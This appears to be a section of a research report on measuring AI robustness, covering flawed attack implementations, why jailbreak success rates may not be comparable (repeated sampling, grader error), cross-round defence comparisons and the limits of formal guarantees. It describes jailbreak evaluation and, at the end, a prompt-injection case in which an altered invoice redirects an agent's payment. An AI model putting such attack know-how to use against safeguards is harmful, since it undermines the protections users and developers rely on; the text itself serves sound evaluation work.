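A test can also be weak because it uses a poor implementation of a good attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers. Each could make at most 2,000 queries per image, counting both ordinary runs of the model and gradient calculations.

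Their score measures how close an attack comes to the best result that any of the attacks achieved. For each attack, they plotted the classifier's accuracy against the size of the permitted change. A strong attack lowers accuracy with small changes, so it leaves little area under its curve. The score is

$$\frac{\text{area with no attack}-\text{area under this attack's curve}}{\text{area with no attack}-\text{area under the best combined curve}}$$

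If the three areas are 10, 7 and 4, the score is 3/6, or 50%. The best combined curve uses the most successful attack for each picture, so a score of 100% means that an attack did as well as all the others together. An attack that nobody has tried could still do better.

One well-known attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in its inventors' version and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. By default, the toolbox ran the search from five random starting points instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack could look for smaller changes. GARD's Armory took its attacks from the toolbox, but this does not mean GARD's tests were weak. The low score came from default settings under a particular limit on queries, and an evaluator could change both.

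The inventors' version of an attack is not always the safest choice. In two sets of tests on larger pictures, APGD scored 36% and 39% in the inventors' version, but 96% and 97% in another library, where the search increased a different measure of error. In each of these comparisons, the versions share a name and would look identical in most published results.

The researchers also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. Crashes are hard to overlook, but a faulty attack that runs normally and finds little can make a defence look good. One simple precaution is to remove the limit on the size of the changes. Any working attack should then succeed on every picture, since it could replace the picture completely. One attack in the benchmark succeeded on only 38% to 43% of them.

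In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of this work, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise users to check attack software carefully before using it to test a model. Running several implementations and counting a success by any of them is also sensible, because no single attack reached 100%.

### Why two success rates may not be comparable

The attack success rate can change even when the defence has not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately.

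One study compared two jailbreak methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method generated 392 answers to each request and chose the most promising one, while the second generated a single answer. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The gap may therefore be due more to the number of tries than to the methods.

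Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repeating requests without any jailbreak on another model. They sampled 50 answers to each of 160 supposedly harmful requests at a highly random setting, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, though that study used a different grader.

Many of the 160 requests were not really harmful. One was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. The researchers judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly violated OpenAI's rules. Models that answer such requests get a high attack success rate without doing anything dangerous.

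Grading errors can also make equally robust systems look different. Suppose two systems each fail on half of all attacks, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it recognises 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured attack success rates are then 46% and 60%. In a similar real case, graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer but rarely made that mistake with other models.

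The same can happen between two rounds of testing, because a new defence may change how the model phrases its refusals. Evaluators should therefore recheck the grader on each new defence and, if they change the grader, regrade some of the old answers.

### Comparing rounds when both sides have changed

Even perfect grading leaves a further problem if attacks and defences both change between rounds. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time in the first round and 30% in the second. The defence might have stayed the same, or it might have improved just as fast as the attacks. To find out, the evaluator can run the old attacks on the new defence and the new attacks on the old defence:

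| | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old defence | 30% | 60% |
| New defence | 10% | 30% |

The published results would contain only the two figures of 30%. The other two figures show that both the attacks and the defence improved. The new defence cuts the new attacks' success rate from 60% to 30%, and the new attacks succeed against the old defence twice as often as the old ones did.

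Now suppose the new attacks succeed only 30% of the time against the old defence, and the other three figures stay the same. The new defence would still be much better against the old attacks, which would succeed 10% of the time instead of 30%, but it would be no better than the old defence against the new attacks. Its builders may simply have trained it on the attacks from the first round. Distinguishing this case from real progress requires testing the old defence against the new attacks.

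The size of the defence's improvement depends on which attacks are used and how it is measured. In the table, the new defence prevents 20 more attacks in 100 when the attacks are old and 30 more when they are new. The proportional reduction is larger for the old attacks, whose success rate falls by two thirds, compared with half for the new ones. Evaluators should publish all four results so that readers can see which comparison supports a claim.

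Some programmes have done part of this. TrojAI's testers ran detectors from each of three rounds on the models from all three rounds. GARD's improvement ratio compares each new defence with a baseline that faces the same attacks. Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The newer model no longer had any universal jailbreaks in biology, but it had a similar or larger number in every other domain. Because the attacks were the same, the difference probably reflects a change in xAI's protections rather than in the attackers' skill.

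However, replaying saved attacks can be misleading. An attack tailored to the new defence may fail on the old one because it targets a part that the old one lacks, which would make the old defence look stronger than it is. It is fairer to rerun the whole search for attacks against each defence, with the same number of attempts. This requires keeping old defences and attack programs working, which TrojAI did not always manage. A round with human attackers cannot be repeated exactly, because the people who took part have learned from it.

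### Guarantees and their limits

A mathematical guarantee is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the system's answer. It does not rely on a sample of attacks, so it also covers attacks within that set that nobody has invented yet.

A very simple classifier shows how this works. It multiplies three measurements by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results and answers "safe" if the total is positive. If the attacker can change each measurement $x_i$ by at most $\epsilon$, the total can fall by at most

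$$\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

where $w_i$ are the weights. Suppose the total for one input is 1.0. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the largest possible fall is 0.2 × 3.5, or 0.7, so the total stays above zero and no permitted attack can change the answer. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the total can fall by 1.05, and a successful attack exists.

In a large neural network, the effects of a change pass through many layers and are much harder to bound. A method may therefore fail to prove an input safe even when no attack on it would work. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that defences with guarantees had not yet matched the robustness of adversarial training. However, a better attack can lower the robustness measured in a test, whereas it can lower a guaranteed figure only if the proof or the software contains a mistake.

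The main limitation of a guarantee is that it covers only the stated set of changes. A guarantee for changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel does not cover a change of 9 steps, a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign. It also ensures only that the classifier's answer will stay the same, so if the classifier already gets a picture wrong, it will still get it wrong after a covered change.

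Text has no agreed limit on how much an attacker can change, so a proof that swapping any two words cannot fool a filter would be little use against someone who rewrites the whole message. For AI agents, a guarantee about actions may be more useful than one about wording. CaMeL comes close to this by fixing the agent's plan, which holds however the attacker words a planted instruction. But fixing the plan does not by itself protect the information the plan uses. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, an attacker who changes the account number on the invoice can still receive the money.
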